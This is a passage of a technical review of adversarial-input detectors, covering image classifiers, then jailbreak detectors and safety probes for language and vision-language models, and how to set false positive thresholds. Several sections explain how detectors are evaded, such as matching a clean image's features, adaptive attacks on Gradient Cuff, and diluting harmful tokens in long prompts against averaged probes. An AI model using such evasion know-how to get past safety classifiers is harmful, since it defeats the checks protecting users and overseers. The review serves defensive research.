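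Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, explain why this result is misleading. The Carlini-Wagner attack doesn't limit the size of the change, so it should always succeed eventually. If it fails, the optimisation has got stuck. Here it gets stuck because the gradient only contains information about how to change the distances to the current nearest neighbours, and lowering the LID may require a different set of neighbours.

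Athalye and colleagues evaded the detector with an attack that did not use LID. They generated images that the network misclassified with high confidence, changing each pixel value by at most 0.015, or about 4/255. The attack reduced the network's accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 2 percent. The detector caught 3 percent of these images at a false positive rate of 2 percent.

Ma and colleagues' measurements may explain why high confidence was enough to evade LID. On CIFAR-10, LID separated adversarial images best in the softmax layer, whose features are the class probabilities. A confident error has almost the same probabilities as a confident correct answer for that class, so it will have similar neighbours in that layer. They had presented LID as a way to study adversarial inputs rather than a complete defence, and left high-confidence attacks for later work.

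### Principal components and tests on whole sets

In 2016, Li and Li built a detector from the principal components of a network's convolutional layers. Each layer has its own linear classifier, and the detector accepts an input only if every classifier accepts it. This works well if each classifier has almost no false positives. On ImageNet, the first classifier caught 80 percent of adversarial images from an early attack with no false positives.

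Carlini and Wagner retrained the detector on their own attack, and the first classifier did much worse. On digits, it caught 62 percent of adversarial images with a false positive rate of 37 percent. On CIFAR-10, it caught 56 percent with a false positive rate of 40 percent. When the detector used all the layers, its false positive rate was 92 percent on digits and 98 percent on CIFAR-10. Errors accumulate quickly across classifiers, so if five classifiers each independently rejected 40 percent of clean images, together they would reject 92 percent.

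Another approach is to test a whole set of images at once, in the hope that a difference too faint to see in one image will show up in many. Grosse and colleagues used the maximum mean discrepancy, which compares the average similarity within each of two sets to the average similarity between them. For images $a, a'$ from one set and $b, b'$ from the other, and a similarity function $k$,

$$\mathrm{MMD}^2 = \mathbb{E}[k(a, a')] + \mathbb{E}[k(b, b')] - 2\,\mathbb{E}[k(a, b)]$$

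To check whether the result is unusually large, the test shuffles the images between the two sets many times and recomputes the result after each shuffle. The sets count as different if the original result exceeds at least 95 percent of the recomputed ones.

The test failed to find a difference between clean images and Carlini-Wagner images, even with sets of 100 digits or 10,000 CIFAR-10 images. Carlini and Wagner take this as evidence that statistical tests would need significant changes to detect adversarial inputs. That conclusion may be too general, because the power of this test depends heavily on the similarity function. A service that has to accept or reject each image as it arrives couldn't use the test anyway, because it works on sets of images.

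### Attacks absent from training

Detectors that learn from known attacks may not recognise a new one. Lee and colleagues tested this by training three detectors on the fast gradient sign method alone and running them on other attacks. The table gives the AUC for a ResNet on CIFAR-10. Their version of kernel density also used the network's confidence.

| Attack in the test | Attack in training | Density and confidence | LID | Mahalanobis |
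|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic iterative method | Same | 0.823 | 0.963 | 0.996 |
| | Fast gradient sign | 0.162 | 0.954 | 0.989 |
| DeepFool | Same | 0.811 | 0.885 | 0.916 |
| | Fast gradient sign | 0.768 | 0.719 | 0.781 |
| Carlini-Wagner | Same | 0.559 | 0.822 | 0.958 |
| | Fast gradient sign | 0.563 | 0.775 | 0.939 |

An AUC of 0.162 is far worse than guessing, because it means the detector scored the clean image as more suspicious than the adversarial one in about five of six pairs. It had probably learned from the fast gradient sign method that low confidence is suspicious, but the basic iterative method can produce very confident errors. Ma and colleagues found the same problem with the dropout score. A detector using that score, trained on the fast gradient method, had an AUC of 0.027 on an iterative attack that continued well past the decision boundary.

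Mahalanobis distance generalized best to unfamiliar attacks, but its results were uneven. Its AUC for detecting DeepFool fell from 0.916 to 0.781 on CIFAR-10 and from 0.957 to 0.722 on house numbers. LID's AUC for detecting the basic iterative method on CIFAR-100 fell from 0.969 to 0.558. An operator can't know which attack will come next, so results for unfamiliar attacks better predict how a detector will perform in use.

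### Copying the features of a clean image

An attacker can also target the features directly. Tramèr and colleagues did this against a generative classifier that Li and colleagues published in 2019. For each class, the classifier estimates how well that class explains the input, and it turns the estimates into logits. On CIFAR-10, it works on features $\Phi(x)$ from an inner layer of an existing image network, VGG. A detector then compares the resulting probabilities $p$ with the average probabilities $\bar p$ of training images in the predicted class, and rejects the input if the Kullback-Leibler divergence is too large:

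$$\sum_k p_k \log \frac{p_k}{\bar p_k}$$

The system looked robust partly because it was complicated, with three networks, random sampling and four terms in each class's score. In the original tests, attacks with an $L_\infty$ limit of 25/255 couldn't bring its accuracy on CIFAR-10 to zero. Tramèr and colleagues found that only one of the four terms differed much between classes. By attacking that term alone with a limit of 8/255, they cut accuracy below 5 percent, and the detector caught only 10 percent of the adversarial images.

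They then found a simpler attack that misled the classifier and the detector together. They picked a clean image $x_t$ from another class and minimised

$$\lVert \Phi(x') - \Phi(x_t) \rVert_2^2$$

This succeeded every time. It is the same idea as logit matching, applied to an earlier layer.

The attack works because everything after $\Phi$, including the detector, depends on the image only through its features. Let $s$ be any score computed from those features. If the adversarial image $x'$ and the clean image $x_t$ satisfy $\Phi(x') = \Phi(x_t)$, then $s(\Phi(x')) = s(\Phi(x_t))$, so a detector that accepts the clean image also accepts the adversarial one. This is true however elaborate the score is, whether it measures density, distance or dimensionality.

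In practice the match is only approximate, and how close it has to be depends on the score. For Mahalanobis distance, the triangle inequality limits the adversarial image's distance from the class mean to the clean image's distance plus the Mahalanobis distance between the two images. In the earlier example with variances of 4 and 0.01, suppose the clean image's squared distance is 1. If the match is off by 0.5 in the low-variance direction, the adversarial image's squared distance could be as high as $(1 + 5)^2 = 36$. If it is off by 0.01, the squared distance is at most $(1 + 0.1)^2 = 1.21$. An attacker should therefore measure the mismatch with Mahalanobis distance rather than ordinary distance, so that the optimisation concentrates on the low-variance directions.

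Copying features is harder when the detector uses several layers. Once the features match in one layer, they match in every later layer computed from it, but earlier layers can still differ. Features in early layers stay close to the pixels, and a small change can't make a cat's pixels match a dog's. The argument above therefore doesn't show that copying will defeat a detector that also uses early layers. But an attacker only has to bring the final score into the accepted range, and inputs misclassified with high confidence did that against LID even though its detector used every layer.

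### Detectors from 2026

In *A Unified Detection Framework for AI-Related Content and Artifacts*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026) revise the Mahalanobis score and use it to detect adversarial inputs, text written by language models, hallucinations and watermarks. They object that Lee and colleagues force all classes to share one covariance, which a few corrupted training examples can distort. They give each class its own covariance and estimate it with the minimum covariance determinant, which uses only the subset of examples with the least spread.

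For example, take the values 1, 2, 3, 4 and 100. Their mean is 22 and their variance is 1,522, so a new value of 20 has a squared distance of only 0.003 and looks ordinary. The four values with the least spread are 1 to 4, with a mean of 2.5 and a variance of 1.25. With this mean and variance, 20 has a squared distance of 245.

A second version of the estimator discards individual features instead of whole examples. Both versions protect the detector from bad reference data, which is a problem when nobody has checked the training set. Neither addresses an attacker who makes an input's features resemble those of good reference data. The detector also still depends on known attacks, because its last step is to train a classifier on scores from both clean and adversarial examples.

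To save computation, Zhang and colleagues first project the features onto a smaller number of random directions. This could remove the signal that Kamoi and Kobayashi identified. In the earlier example, projecting the two features onto a single direction halfway between them gives a variance of about 2. The short step's score falls from 25 to 0.06, while the long step's stays at about 2.2. The risk is smaller when the number of random directions is well above the number of high-variance components, because the projection then keeps some low-variance combinations.

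*NeuroTrace* (Ben Hmida, Khan and colleagues, 2026) replaces the fixed formula with a learned one. It records a network's activity as a graph. Each node stands for a channel or a neuron and stores the mean, length and sparsity of its activations. Edges connect nodes in successive layers and carry the network's weights. The graph leaves out nodes with weak activations, so each input produces a different graph. A second neural network, designed for graphs, then uses the graph to classify the input as clean or adversarial.

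The training data contains 800 clean and 800 adversarial CIFAR-10 images for each of six attacks. Detectors tested on the same attack they were trained on had accuracy and AUC above 96 percent for all six. Ben Hmida and colleagues also trained detectors on attacks that use the network's gradients and tested them on attacks that don't, and the reverse. They report that the detectors generalise to attacks absent from training. Extracting a graph takes 15 to 25 milliseconds per image on one graphics processor.

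These results come from an easy test. The attacks could change each input value by up to 0.3, nearly ten times the usual limit of 8/255, which is often plainly visible. None of the test protocols includes an adaptive attack. The weights are the same for every input, so the graph depends only on the activations, and an attacker who makes the activations look ordinary will produce an ordinary graph.

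An earlier learned detector suggests that smaller changes may be harder to catch. In 2017, Metzen and colleagues attached a detection network to a classifier's inner layers. Carlini and Wagner rebuilt the detector and found that it caught 99 percent of simple attacks, but only 81 percent of Carlini-Wagner attacks made without knowledge of the detector, at a false positive rate of 28 percent. An adaptive attack defeated it completely while increasing the mean $L_2$ change only from 0.17 to 0.23.

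Ben Hmida and colleagues measure the detection rate at a false positive rate of 1 percent. But each CIFAR-10 test of a single attack has only 200 clean images, so the threshold for that rate depends on just two of them.

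## Detecting adversarial prompts and images sent to language models

The definition of an adversarial input that works for image classifiers doesn't carry over to language models, which write their answers one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Text is discrete, so an attacker can replace a token but can't change it slightly, as they could a pixel. There is also no single correct class, since many answers to a prompt may be acceptable and random sampling gives a different one each time. Finally, the attacker is usually the user, who wants an answer that the developer trained the model to refuse. They have nobody to hide the prompt from, so they have no reason to keep their changes small.

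A jailbreak prompt is written to get a language model to give an answer it is meant to refuse. Some jailbreaks add a string of odd-looking tokens found by optimisation, and others rewrite, translate or encode the request. A plainly worded harmful request isn't a jailbreak, although some detectors and benchmarks treat the two alike. The difference matters when interpreting a detection rate, because detecting plain requests adds little protection if the model already refuses them.

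Jailbreaks lower the quality of a model's answers. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Opus 4 a set of difficult science questions. It answered 74.2 percent correctly when asked normally, 32.3 percent under one jailbreak and 49 percent under another.

### Gradient Cuff

Gradient Cuff, which Hu, Chen and Ho (2024) introduced in *Gradient Cuff*, is the closest equivalent of the loss-based detectors for images. A language model has no predicted class to compute a loss from, so they define a refusal loss:

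$$\phi(x) = 1 - p(x)$$

$p(x)$ is the probability that the model refuses prompt $x$. The detector estimates it by sampling $N$ answers and taking the fraction that contain a phrase such as "I'm sorry" or "I cannot". If the model refuses three times out of ten, then $f(x)$, the estimated probability that it doesn't refuse, is 0.7.

Counting phrases has no gradient, so the detector estimates one from random perturbations. It draws $P$ random vectors $u_i$ and adds each in turn, scaled by a small number $\mu$, to the embedding of every token in the prompt. It then samples new answers and records how the refusal loss changes:

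$$g(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{P} \frac{f(e(x) \oplus \mu u_i) - f(e(x))}{\mu}\, u_i$$

where $e(x)$ stands for the prompt's embeddings and $\oplus$ adds the same vector to all of them. With $N = P = 10$ and $\mu = 0.02$, the whole procedure is:

1. Sample ten answers to the prompt. Reject it if $f(x)$ is below 0.5, meaning the model refused at least six times.
2. Otherwise, shift the embeddings in ten random directions and sample ten answers for each.
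3. Compute $g(x)$ and reject the prompt if its length exceeds a threshold $t$.

The operator sets the threshold $t$ using only benign prompts. Suppose there are 1,000 of them and the operator will accept a 5 percent false positive rate. If the refusal check in step 1 rejects 12, the operator chooses $t$ so that the gradient check in step 3 rejects at most 38 more.

Gradient Cuff uses the slope of the refusal loss rather than its curvature. A loss that fell at a constant rate in one direction could have a large gradient but no curvature. The method is most similar to the noise tests for images, since it also measures how random perturbations change the output. The sharpness score for BERT classifiers is instead based on a search for the most damaging perturbation.

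The gradient check's formula adds up the ten directions, but the code probably averages them. On LLaMA-2-7B-Chat, the median and upper quartile of the published norms for one attack were both 1,013, which is about what an average would give if the model never refused the original prompt and always refused the shifted copies. On this scale, LLaMA-2's threshold of 429 corresponds to a rise of about 42 percentage points in the refusal rate, and Vicuna-7B's threshold of 131 to a rise of 13 points, if the rise is the same in every direction.

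Sampling error alone can produce a norm that large. If Vicuna refuses a prompt one time in ten regardless of the shift, the number of refusals will still vary between samples of ten answers, and the norm will be roughly 130. The gradient check can therefore reject a prompt because the model occasionally refuses it, even where the refusal loss is flat.

Hu and colleagues tested the detector on 100 harmful requests, each disguised by six kinds of jailbreak, and on 100 benign prompts from a public chatbot site. The table shows the share of each that the system refused.

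| Detector | LLaMA-2, benign | LLaMA-2, jailbreaks | Vicuna, benign | Vicuna, jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal check only | 1.2% | 69.8% | 0.8% | 29.6% |
| Both checks, 1% allowed | 1.2% | 79.7% | 1.0% | 53.6% |
| Both checks, 5% allowed | 2.2% | 88.3% | 3.4% | 74.3% |

The gradient check makes a large difference, especially on Vicuna. But these figures also count prompts that pass the detector and the model then refuses. Vicuna refused 23.3 percent of the jailbreaks without any detector.

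The results also depend on the attack. With false positives limited to 5 percent, the system refused every Base64-encoded request on Vicuna but only 49.2 percent of those from AutoDAN, which evolves fluent prompts. Fluent attacks are even harder to detect with a perplexity filter, which rejects text that a language model finds improbable. On the same model, such a filter stopped all the prompts with optimised suffixes but only 1.4 percent of AutoDAN's.

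An answer can be harmless even if it contains no refusal phrase. The jailbreaks' success rate against undefended Vicuna was 76.7 percent when every answer without such a phrase counted as a success, but 46.4 percent when GPT-4 judged the answers. Gradient Cuff reduced the GPT-4-judged rate to 13.0 percent, so it helps by both measures.

The full procedure takes 110 queries to the model. Processing them in batches limits the delay, but on Vicuna the average time still rose from 0.41 to 4.59 seconds and memory use from 26 to 42 gigabytes. A prompt that fails the refusal check needs only ten queries, but nearly all benign prompts pass it and need all 110, so ordinary users wait the longest.

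Hu and colleagues also adapted three of the attacks to the detector. One was PAIR, in which a second language model keeps rewriting the prompt. The adaptive version needed only the system's replies, not the model's weights, and cut the refusal rate on Vicuna from 69.4 to 35.6 percent. In the other five combinations of attack and model, the rate changed by at most 5.2 percentage points.

Those five results are weaker evidence of robustness than they look. The adapted suffix attack, for example, lowered the median gradient norm on Vicuna from 876 to 636, but needed to lower it below 131. Hu and colleagues explain that this attack is much harder to optimise than the original. As with the early tests of local intrinsic dimensionality (LID), a better search might succeed where this one failed.

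### Hidden states and weight gradients

Checking a model's internal features is faster than sampling its answers. For each token, every layer of a language model computes a list of numbers called a hidden state. A detector can compare a prompt's hidden states with those of known prompts, much as the image detectors compare an image's features with those of training images.

MTK, one of several such detectors that Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) evaluate in *Beyond AUROC*, stores 800 benign and 800 malicious reference prompts. At each layer, it orders the references by their distance from the new prompt and averages the ranks of the $k$ nearest benign ones:

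$$r = \frac{k+1}{2} + \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k} m_j$$

where $m_j$ is the number of malicious references closer than the $j$-th benign one. Suppose that $k = 3$ and the closest references are, in order, benign, malicious, benign, malicious, malicious and benign. The benign ones have ranks 1, 3 and 6, so $r$ is 3.33. MTK then checks whether the sequence of ranks across the layers is unusual for a benign prompt.

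A jailbreak may not resemble other malicious prompts. On three of the four models that Tehabsim and colleagues tested, prompts from one family of suffix attacks had fewer malicious references nearby than benign prompts did. MTK can flag such a prompt only for being unusual. HiddenDetect measures the cosine between the hidden states and a direction associated with refusal, rather than distances to references. Tehabsim and colleagues found that detectors of this general kind catch far fewer attacks at low false positive rates than their AUCs suggest. They also cite earlier work in which attackers evaded detectors based on internal features by optimising against them.

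*GradSafe* (Xie, Fang and colleagues, 2024) uses gradients with respect to the model's weights, like the gradient similarity detector for images. A prompt has no class from which to compute a loss, so *GradSafe* pairs every prompt with the answer "Sure" and computes the loss for that answer. It then compares the gradient of this loss with the gradients of known unsafe prompts.

GradSafe splits a prompt's gradient, which has one entry per model weight (about 7 billion for the version of Llama-2 it uses), into roughly 2.5 million rows and columns. It keeps the rows and columns where two unsafe reference prompts have similar gradients and two safe prompts don't. A new prompt's score is the average cosine similarity between its gradient and the unsafe reference gradient over those rows and columns. GradSafe rejects prompts that score above 0.25.

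GradSafe selects slices using very little data. It averages the gradients of two prompts to form the unsafe reference, then compares the same two gradients with that average. Even two unrelated gradients of equal length would each have a cosine of 0.71 with their average, so some of the similarity is automatic. The tests on separate benchmarks don't have this problem.

GradSafe needs only four reference prompts. On ToxicChat, a collection of real user prompts, it caught 66.7 percent of the toxic ones, and about a quarter of the prompts it flagged were harmless. Llama Guard, a safety classifier made by fine-tuning the same model on about 10,000 examples, caught only 39.6 percent, with nearly the same share of false alarms.

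XSTest contains 200 unsafe prompts and 250 safe ones, to test whether a system is too cautious. GradSafe's published precision and recall on XSTest imply that it caught 190 of the unsafe prompts and rejected 32 of the safe ones, a false positive rate of 12.8 percent. Xie and colleagues use "unsafe" and "jailbreak" interchangeably, but neither benchmark consists mainly of jailbreaks, so their results mostly show how well the score recognises harmful requests.

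### Dimensionality and the curvature of text

*CurvaLID* (Yung, Huang and colleagues, 2025) adapts LID to prompts and adds a score called text curvature. It computes both from the features of a separate small network, trained to tell which of four benign collections a prompt came from, so neither measure uses the protected model.

The LID estimate compares the average distance $\mu$ to the $k$ nearest neighbours with the distance $w$ to the farthest of them:

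$$\mathrm{LID} = \frac{\mu}{w - \mu}$$

For neighbours at distances 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, this gives 3/2, or 1.5, close to the 1.53 from the logarithmic formula used for images. Yung and colleagues also multiply by $k$, which rescales every score equally. Their scores averaged 3.5 for benign prompts and 19.5 for adversarial ones. Computing LID separately for each word didn't work, because the nearest neighbours were mostly punctuation and common words such as articles.

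Text curvature has nothing to do with the curvature of a loss. For the vectors $u$ and $v$ of two consecutive words, with angle $\theta$ between them, it is

$$\frac{\theta}{1/\lVert u \rVert + 1/\lVert v \rVert}$$

Two vectors of length 2 at an angle of 60 degrees (1.05 radians) score 1.05, and doubling both lengths doubles the score. In the network's inner layers, the average score was at least 30 percent higher for adversarial prompts.

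A classifier combining the two scores caught all 1,319 adversarial test prompts and wrongly rejected 1.6 percent of 1,200 benign ones. These figures probably overstate how well it would work in practice, because the benign test prompts came from the same four collections that the small network had learned to recognise. The classifier might mistake benign prompts from other sources for attacks more often.

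The same weakness is clearer in the test on other languages. CurvaLID caught 99.3 percent of adversarial prompts in nine languages, but all the benign prompts came from the four English collections. A detector that rejected everything not in English would have done equally well. Yung and colleagues would need to test benign prompts in those nine languages to rule out that CurvaLID was only detecting the language.

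### Probes in deployed systems

The detectors that companies have put into service are simpler. A linear probe is a logistic regression on the hidden states of one layer, trained on prompts that people or other models have labelled as harmful or harmless. For a prompt of $n$ tokens with hidden states $h_1, \dots, h_n$, its score is

$$s = b + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} w \cdot h_j$$

where training sets the weights $w$ and the constant $b$. The protected model has already computed the hidden states, so the probe adds very little work. Anthropic reported in 2025 that linear probes performed about as well as a separate classifier 2 percent the size of the protected model.

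Averaging a probe's token scores can hide a harmful passage in a long prompt. Suppose 100 harmful tokens score 8 each and sit among 10,000 harmless ones that score −2. The average is −1.9, and the probe accepts the prompt. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, had this problem with probes for detecting requests for help with cyberattacks. Training on long prompts would have cost over ten times as much, so they changed how the probe combines its token scores.

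One of their designs, MultiMax, uses the highest token score instead of the average. This finds a short harmful passage, but it also gives a long harmless prompt more chances to trigger the probe. If one harmless token in 100,000 scored above the threshold, independently of the others, the probe would reject about 10 percent of harmless prompts with 10,000 tokens. Another design averages scores over windows of ten tokens and uses the highest average, which reduces the effect of a single unusually high score.

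Kramár and colleagues then combined a probe with a language model that classifies prompts. If the probe's score is very low or very high, that score alone determines the classification. Otherwise, the prompt goes to the language model. Sending 8 percent of prompts to the language model gave a lower error than using either component alone, though the error bars were wide. Google has since deployed probes based on this work in Gemini, but Kramár and colleagues report that their techniques don't significantly reduce the success rate of adaptive attacks.

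Cunningham and colleagues, at Anthropic, score the model's answer as well as the prompt. Some jailbreaks produce an answer in coded language that looks harmless alone but is easier to recognise as harmful alongside the prompt that set up the code. Their probe produces a score after every token and, during training, averages these scores over a sliding window so that one misleading token has less influence. The probe screens all traffic and sends suspicious exchanges to a stronger classifier, which is also combined with a probe. A high false positive rate is acceptable at the first stage because the initial probe only passes exchanges on and never refuses them.

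In a trial on real traffic, the complete system flagged 0.05 percent of exchanges. Some of those were presumably real attacks, so the share it flagged wrongly was lower. The system needed less than a fortieth of the computation of a single large classifier that checked every exchange.

In more than 1,700 hours, people paid to break the system found no jailbreak that drew detailed answers to all eight forbidden questions. This is a stronger test than a fixed collection of old jailbreaks, since people can change their approach after each refusal. But the result depends on who is trying. Paid testers also found no such jailbreak in the previous version, which had no probes, but experts outside the programme later did, with considerable effort and automated tools. Cunningham and colleagues don't report a similar outside effort against the version with probes.

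### Images that change what the model perceives

Vision-language models accept images as well as text, so attackers can again make small changes to pixels. Such an attack can work without making the model break any rule. When Zhang and colleagues tested commercial systems in 2026, the model answered normally, but as if it had been shown a different picture. A detector that looks for refusals or harmful requests has little to find in such an exchange.

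In one experiment, researchers altered eight photographs of famous historical events so that image models would associate them with the words "fake news". They then asked each system five times per image whether the photograph was real. Gemini 3 Pro Image Preview called the events fake every time, Grok 4.2 did so 97.5 percent of the time, GPT-5.4 67.5 percent and Claude Opus 4.6 37.5 percent.

Making a model mistake an image for a chosen target is harder than making it misidentify the image. Zhang and colleagues altered 90 portraits to make one public figure pass for another. Four systems failed to name the real person in 84 to 96 percent of cases, but they named the intended one in only 22 to 54 percent. Text in the image also makes the attack harder, because the models read it well. Pictures of medicine boxes needed changes of up to 32/255, four times the usual limit. Even changes within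 that limit can be visible at high resolution.

Attackers can also test images privately before using one. If a defence stops 95 percent of attempts and the attempts are independent, an attacker who makes 20 attempts has a 64 percent chance of getting at least one through.

*Sparse Autoencoders as Plug-and-Play Firewalls for Adversarial Attack Detection in VLMs* (2026) introduces SAEgis, a detector for images like these. SAEgis uses an autoencoder, a small network that converts its input into another set of numbers and then reconstructs the input from them. The autoencoder converts each hidden state into 32,768 numbers, called sparse features, of which at most 64 can be nonzero. Because so few are active at once, each feature tends to respond to a particular recurring pattern.

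The autoencoder learns from ordinary images, but choosing which features to monitor requires examples of attacks. The model divides an image into patches and treats each as a token. For a feature with activation $a_t$ at token $t$, SAEgis computes

$$\max_t a_t \cdot \ln(1 + \text{number of tokens where } a_t > 0)$$

A feature that reaches an activation of 6 at a single token scores 4.2, and one that reaches 2 across 50 tokens scores 7.9. The detector keeps the 256 features whose average score rises most from clean to adversarial images. For a new image, it computes the average number of these features active per token and rejects the image if that number exceeds a threshold. The threshold is set using 100 clean images, with a target false positive rate of 2 percent.

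The developers tested SAEgis on Qwen2.5-VL-3B, an openly available model. They chose the features using SSA-CWA, an attack from 2023, and tested them on M-Attack, a stronger one from 2025, to see whether SAEgis could recognise an unfamiliar attack. The table gives the detection rate on three sets of images, at false positive rates of 0 to 3 percent. The last column gives the results for a simpler detector that compares ordinary hidden states with the averages for clean and adversarial images.

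| Images | Projection layer | First vision layer | Three layers | Ordinary hidden states, three layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIPS17 photographs | 35% | 91% | 99% | 100% |
| LLaVA photographs | 58% | 98% | 99% | 100% |
| Medical images | 30% | 83% | 90% | 88% |

Different features respond to the two attacks in the projection layer, which passes visual information to the language model. In the first vision layer, many more features respond to both. The developers suggest that early layers respond to fine textures, which vary less between attacks. Using three layers gives the best results, but this is also true for ordinary hidden states, so sparse features have no clear advantage against an unfamiliar attack.

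They do help with unfamiliar kinds of images. When the features and threshold were chosen on one set of images and tested on another, an average of 93.1 percent of the images SAEgis flagged were adversarial, compared with 71.4 percent for the simpler detector. Its false positive rate could still be far from the target. With features and a threshold chosen on medical images, SAEgis caught every NIPS17 photograph altered by FOA-Attack, another recent method, but the published precision implies it also flagged 22 of the 100 clean ones. These attacks were all oblivious, meaning they weren't designed to evade the detector.

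## Setting the threshold and the false positive rate

A score becomes a detector once the operator picks a threshold, and the threshold fixes the false positive rate. Picking it takes clean data and no attacks:

1. Set aside clean inputs that played no part in training the network or the detector.
2. Compute the score of each one.
3. Choose a false positive rate, say 1 percent, and set the threshold at the score that about 1 percent of these inputs exceed. This is the 0.99 quantile of the clean scores.
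4. Run the finished detector on fresh clean inputs and count how many it rejects.

Step 1 matters because detectors usually score training data as more ordinary than new data. A threshold set on training data is therefore too low, and the detector rejects too many new inputs. The held-out set should also include clean inputs that the network misclassifies, since these will occur in use.

Some researchers choose the threshold that catches, say, 95 percent of known attacks. This does not control the false positive rate, which ranged from 4 to 30 percent for the sharpness detector. The threshold also depends on the attacks used to set it, and nobody has samples of future attacks. For this reason, SAEgis sets its threshold using only clean images. Known attacks are still useful for training a score and for measuring the detection rate once the threshold is fixed.

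### What 1,000 clean scores can guarantee

Suppose the operator has 1,000 clean scores and wants a false positive rate of 1 percent. The threshold is the 991st smallest score, and the detector rejects anything higher. If a new clean input comes from the same source as the others, its score is equally likely to take any of the 1,001 places in the combined ranking. The detector rejects the input if its score ranks in the top ten, which happens with probability 10/1,001, just under 1 percent.

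This is the conformal method. In general, it gives each input a p-value,

$$p = \frac{1 + \text{number of clean scores at least as high}}{n + 1}$$

where $n$ is the number of clean scores, and rejects the input if $p$ is at or below the target. The method assumes nothing about the shape of the score's distribution, so it works with any score.

However, Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021) point out in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* that the guarantee is only an average over all the sets of clean data the operator might have collected. Each operator has just one set, and the detector's true false positive rate depends on which one. If the scores are continuous, the rate in this example follows a Beta(10, 991) distribution. The mean is 1 percent, and the rate has a 95 percent probability of falling between about 0.5 and 1.7 percent. An operator with an unlucky set could therefore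 reject 1.7 percent of clean inputs without knowing it.

The relative error in the false positive rate depends on how many clean scores lie above the threshold, so low targets need many clean scores. A target of 0.01 percent needs about 100,000 to reach the same relative precision. SAEgis used 100 clean images and a target of 2 percent. With those numbers, the conformal rule would leave the true rate anywhere between 0.2 and 5.4 percent.

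The Neyman-Pearson approach protects against an unlucky set. Tong, Feng and Li (2016), in *Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)*, simulated 1,000 datasets and set a threshold on each by the plain quantile, with a target of 5 percent. The true rate was above the target in about half of them, and cross-validation did no better. Their rule lets the operator choose both a target $\alpha$ and a tolerated probability $\delta$ of missing it. If the threshold is the $k$-th smallest of $n$ clean scores, then

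$$P(\text{true rate} > \alpha) \leq \sum_{j=k}^{n} \binom{n}{j} (1-\alpha)^j \alpha^{n-j}$$

and the rule takes the smallest $k$ that brings the right-hand side down to $\delta$. With 1,000 scores and a 1 percent target, the 991st score gives a 46 percent chance of exceeding the target. Getting that chance below 5 percent takes the 996th score. The expected false positive rate is then only 0.5 percent, so the operator pays for the guarantee with some missed attacks.

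With too few clean inputs, even a threshold set at the highest clean score can't ensure the target false positive rate with the required confidence. For a target rate $\alpha$ and confidence $1-\delta$, the number of clean inputs $n$ must satisfy $(1-\alpha)^n \leq \delta$. At 95 percent confidence, that means at least 299 clean inputs for a 1 percent target and 2,995 for a 0.1 percent target.

Both guarantees assume that the operator chose the target before looking at the results. An operator who compares many thresholds before choosing one needs a guarantee that covers all of them at once. Bates and colleagues provide one by enlarging the p-values. An input that scores higher than all 1,000 clean inputs normally gets a p-value of 0.001. Their adjustment raises this to about 0.0046, with a 10 percent chance that the guarantee fails.

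The false positive rate measured in the final check also has sampling error. A detector that rejects none of 1,000 fresh clean inputs could still have a false positive rate of about 0.3 percent, because a detector with that rate has a 5 percent chance of producing no false alarms in 1,000 trials. Showing that the rate is below 0.01 percent requires about 30,000 clean inputs with no false alarms.

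### When attacks are rare

Rates that low matter because most services receive far more clean inputs than attacks. Suppose a service receives a million inputs, 100 of them adversarial, and its detector catches 90 percent of attacks:

| False positive rate | Attacks caught | False alarms | Share of alarms that are attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| 0.1% | 90 | 1,000 | 8% |
| 0.01% | 90 | 100 | 47% |

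If $\pi$ is the share of inputs that are attacks, $d$ the detection rate and $f$ the false positive rate, the last column is

$$\frac{\pi d}{\pi d + (1-\pi) f}$$

At a false positive rate of 1 percent, catching every attack instead of 90 percent of them would raise the share of alarms that are attacks only from 0.9 to 1.0 percent.

Axelsson (2000) made this argument about software that looks for break-ins in computer logs. In the paper's example, a site logs a million records a day and has two intrusions, each affecting about ten records. Even if the software caught all of those records, it would need a false positive rate of 1 in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be real. Axelsson also cited research on power station and paper mill operators, which suggests that people stop trusting an alarm well before half of its warnings are false.

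If a detector rejects inputs automatically, no operator gets tired of reviewing alarms, but the 9,999 false alarms block ordinary users' inputs. The harm is smaller if the detector only passes flagged inputs to a stronger classifier, as in Anthropic's system.

*Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (2020) recommends discussing false positives in relation to the base rate, and reporting precision (the share of alarms that are attacks) along with the detection rate. Precision depends on the share of test inputs that are attacks. With equal numbers of clean and adversarial inputs, a detector that catches 98 percent of attacks at a false positive rate of 2 percent has a precision of 98 percent. With one attack in every 10,000 inputs, the same detector has a precision of 0.5 percent.

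### Combined tests and separate thresholds

Many detectors run several tests and reject an input that fails any of them. If ten independent tests each reject 1 percent of clean inputs, together they reject $1 - 0.99^{10}$, or 9.6 percent. This is why the hidden-layer cascade had false positive rates of 92 and 98 percent, and why the noise test needed looser thresholds with more noise sources.

When a detector combines several tests, the simplest way to keep its overall false positive rate within a target is to divide the target by the number of tests. Ten tests at 0.1 percent each reject at most 1 percent of clean inputs in total, whether or not the tests are independent. If the tests tend to reject the same clean inputs, this is stricter than necessary. In that case, the operator can instead use the smallest of the ten p-values for each input as a single score and set a threshold for it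 on a separate set of clean data.

If a detector rejects only the inputs that fail every test, its false positive rate can't exceed the lowest rate among the individual tests, but an adversarial input has to pass only one test to be accepted.

A global threshold can also spread false positives unevenly across classes. Suppose a network has ten equally common classes, and clean images that it labels "bird" tend to get high scores. The detector might reject 5.5 percent of those images and 0.5 percent of the images in every other class, and the overall rate would still be 1 percent. The other classes would be easier to attack, because an adversarial image labeled "truck" could score higher than 99 percent of real trucks and still be accepted.

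A separate threshold for each predicted class fixes this but needs more data. Splitting 1,000 clean scores evenly among ten classes leaves 100 for each. The conformal threshold for a 1 percent target is then the highest of those 100 scores, and the true rate for that class could be anywhere from 0.03 to 3.6 percent. The Neyman-Pearson rule needs 299 clean inputs in every class. With less data, the operator can subtract each class's median score, divide by its spread, and use one threshold for all the rescaled scores.

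### Equal AUC, unequal detection

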